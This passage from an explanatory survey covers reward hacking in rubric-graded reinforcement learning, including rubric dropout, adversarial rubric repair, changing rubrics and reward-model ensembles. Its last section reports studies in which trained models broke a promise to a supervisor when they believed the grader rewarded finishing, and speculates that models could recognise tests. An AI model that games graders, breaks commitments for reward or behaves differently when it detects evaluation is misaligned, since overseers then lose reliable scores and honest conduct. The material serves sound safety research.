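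The paper suggests that dropout adds noise mainly to rewards that depend on one criterion. Suppose two answers are each 4 points above their group's average. The first gains all 4 points on one criterion, and the second gains 1 point on each of four criteria. If training drops each criterion half the time, both have an average lead of 2 points. But the first answer's lead is always either 4 or 0, while the second's is between 1 and 3 about 88% of the time. Noise slows learning, so a trick that satisfies one criterion should spread more slowly than a broad improvement. The paper presents this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

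The experiments used Qwen3 models of three sizes, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. The held-out evaluator was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much. It graded answers to new questions, using rubrics written for those questions. The table compares the highest score Sonnet gave each model trained without dropout to the average scores late in training, from step 400 to step 600.

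| Model and subject | Peak, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropped | Late, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout usually raised the late scores, but they stayed below the peak. It therefore reduces the drop in score from stopping late but doesn't replace stopping in time. In science, stopping the largest model at its peak without dropout would have given a score of 67.5, about 10 points more than continuing with dropout.

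Nearly every figure comes from a single run. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine, which the researchers trained twice with half the criteria dropped. The second run scored 23.1, no better than training without dropout, so the 3-point gain in the table may be due to chance. The science results for the largest model are more convincing, since both dropout rates raised the score by more than 6 points.

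Dropout works less well when a rubric repeats a requirement in different words, as rubrics often do. If three criteria state the same requirement and training drops each one independently half the time, the requirement disappears only one time in eight. Block dropout groups similarly worded criteria and drops each group together, so the requirement disappears half the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout across the six combinations of model and subject. However, the 2.8 comes from the second pair of runs for the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine. In the first pair, block dropout scored 1.1 points lower.

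Dropout also does little about a judge that is generally too lenient. Late in the largest model's medical training, the training judge credited and the held-out evaluator rejected 40% of all criteria. Dropping half the criteria reduced this share only to 37%. If self-praise makes a judge more lenient on every criterion, it will raise the score whichever criteria remain.

### Attacking the rubric before training

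*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricArmor, a method for finding gaps in a rubric before any training. A language model acting as an attacker tries to write an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task. In one example, the answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. A rubric that checks only the name of the capital gives this answer full marks.

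An attack succeeds if the answer gets full marks and a quality judge confirms, without seeing the rubric or the score, that the flaw is real and serious. A repair model then revises the rubric. RubricArmor keeps the revision only if the flawed answer loses marks and a reviewer finds that the valid criteria are intact. The cycle stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

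Yang and colleagues first tested whether the rubrics could identify the better of two answers. The repaired rubrics averaged 77.1% accuracy over nine test sets, compared with 70.1% before repair and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible flaws instead of writing out flawed answers. The improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them, since the rubrics grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark.

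They then trained three models on 2,000 user requests. With the repaired rubrics, Qwen2.5-7B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 28.9% to 33.6%, compared with 30.2% with the unrepaired rubrics. Its score on difficult HealthBench questions rose from 28.9 to 32.2, compared with 29.6 with the unrepaired rubrics.

These results show that models trained with the repaired rubrics were better, but they don't measure how much those models exploited the rubrics. Yang and colleagues did not compare the training reward with a held-out score over the course of training, and they call their evidence on reward hacking indirect. The same language model also served as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, so a flaw it doesn't recognise would probably survive. It would catch the page of true facts about other bridges in the earlier rubric example, for instance, only if it rated padding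 as a serious failure.

Repairing a rubric so that its criteria state the required facts leaves a weak judge less to infer. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the repaired rubrics raised accuracy on one benchmark from 63.4% to 71.5%. Even with a repaired rubric, a judge can still credit an answer for criteria the answer doesn't meet.

### Rubrics that change during training

DR Tulu, which writes long answers from web searches, revises its rubrics while the model trains. A language model compares the answers sampled for a question and writes new criteria for the strengths and faults it finds, such as the criterion against copying mentioned earlier. The system keeps the criteria on which the current answers' scores differ most and discards those on which they no longer differ.

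The trained model outperformed other open research systems on four benchmarks of long answers. Those systems also differed from it in training data and search tools, so the comparison can't show how much the changing rubrics contributed.

Yang and colleagues point out that rubrics of this kind respond only to behaviour the policy has already produced. Comparing answers also works poorly if they all share the same fault. *Rubric Dropout* suggests caution about favouring criteria that separate the sampled answers. Giving such criteria more weight in a fixed rubric led to a late score of 27.0 in medicine, below the 28.2 of ordinary training. New criteria might prevent this problem by penalising the tricks the policy is learning.

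### Several reward models at once

A trainer can also score each answer with several reward models, known as an ensemble, and combine their scores cautiously. For example, the trainer can use the lowest score, or take the average and subtract a penalty when the models disagree.

| Answer | Scores from three models | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
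| Trick that fools two models | 1.0, 1.0, 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.2 |
| Trick that fools all three | 1.0, 1.0, 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.9 |

The average ranks both tricks above the honest answer. The lowest score catches the first trick but not the second.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) tested both cautious options in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a larger reward model as the standard of true quality, much as Gao and colleagues had. Both options greatly reduced the fall in quality under heavy optimisation. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because the members can share errors. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning.

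If three models were each independently fooled by 10% of tricks, only one trick in a thousand would fool all three. If they shared every weakness, one in ten would. Rubric judges seem to share many weaknesses, since the weak and strong judges that Mahmoud and colleagues studied made the same kinds of errors in nearly the same proportions. Using several models also multiplies the cost of scoring.

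### Could varied graders teach a model to please graders?

Dropout, changing rubrics and ensembles make it harder for one narrow trick to keep earning rewards. They might also favour a more general strategy, in which the model infers what its current grader rewards and produces that.

In an invented example, training multiplies the odds of any strategy that always works by 3,000, and a general strategy starts out 1,000 times rarer than a simple trick. With one grader, which the trick fools, the odds of both grow equally and the general strategy stays 1,000 times rarer. With ten graders, a trick that fools only one gets a tenth of the reinforcement, so its odds grow by a factor of only 3,000^0.1, or about 2.2. The general strategy's odds still grow by a factor of 3,000, so it ends up slightly more common than the trick.

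*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to explore the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework that could help test such hypotheses by measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

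Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured whether real models behave this way. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each version on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents stating the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that the models could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

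| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing (%) | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 | 24 |
| Late in training | 87 | 9 |

The difference between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's honesty depended far more on its belief about the grader's preference. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests had a similar effect, raising its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

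Højmark and colleagues argue that widening the range of training tasks may not solve the problem. A model that correctly predicts what each grader will reward scores as highly as one that does what its developers intend, so training does not favour the second. Such a model might also score well with a held-out evaluator if it recognises that someone is testing it. This is partly why the researchers taught the beliefs through documents instead of stating them in the prompt.

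The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

Neither van der Weij and colleagues nor Højmark and colleagues set out to test dropout, changing rubrics or ensembles. The concern is also weaker for a small RAG model that is always scored by the same faithfulness checker than for a large model trained on many tasks with different graders. A direct test would train one copy of a model with a fixed judge and another with a changing set of judges, then measure how much each copy's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader.
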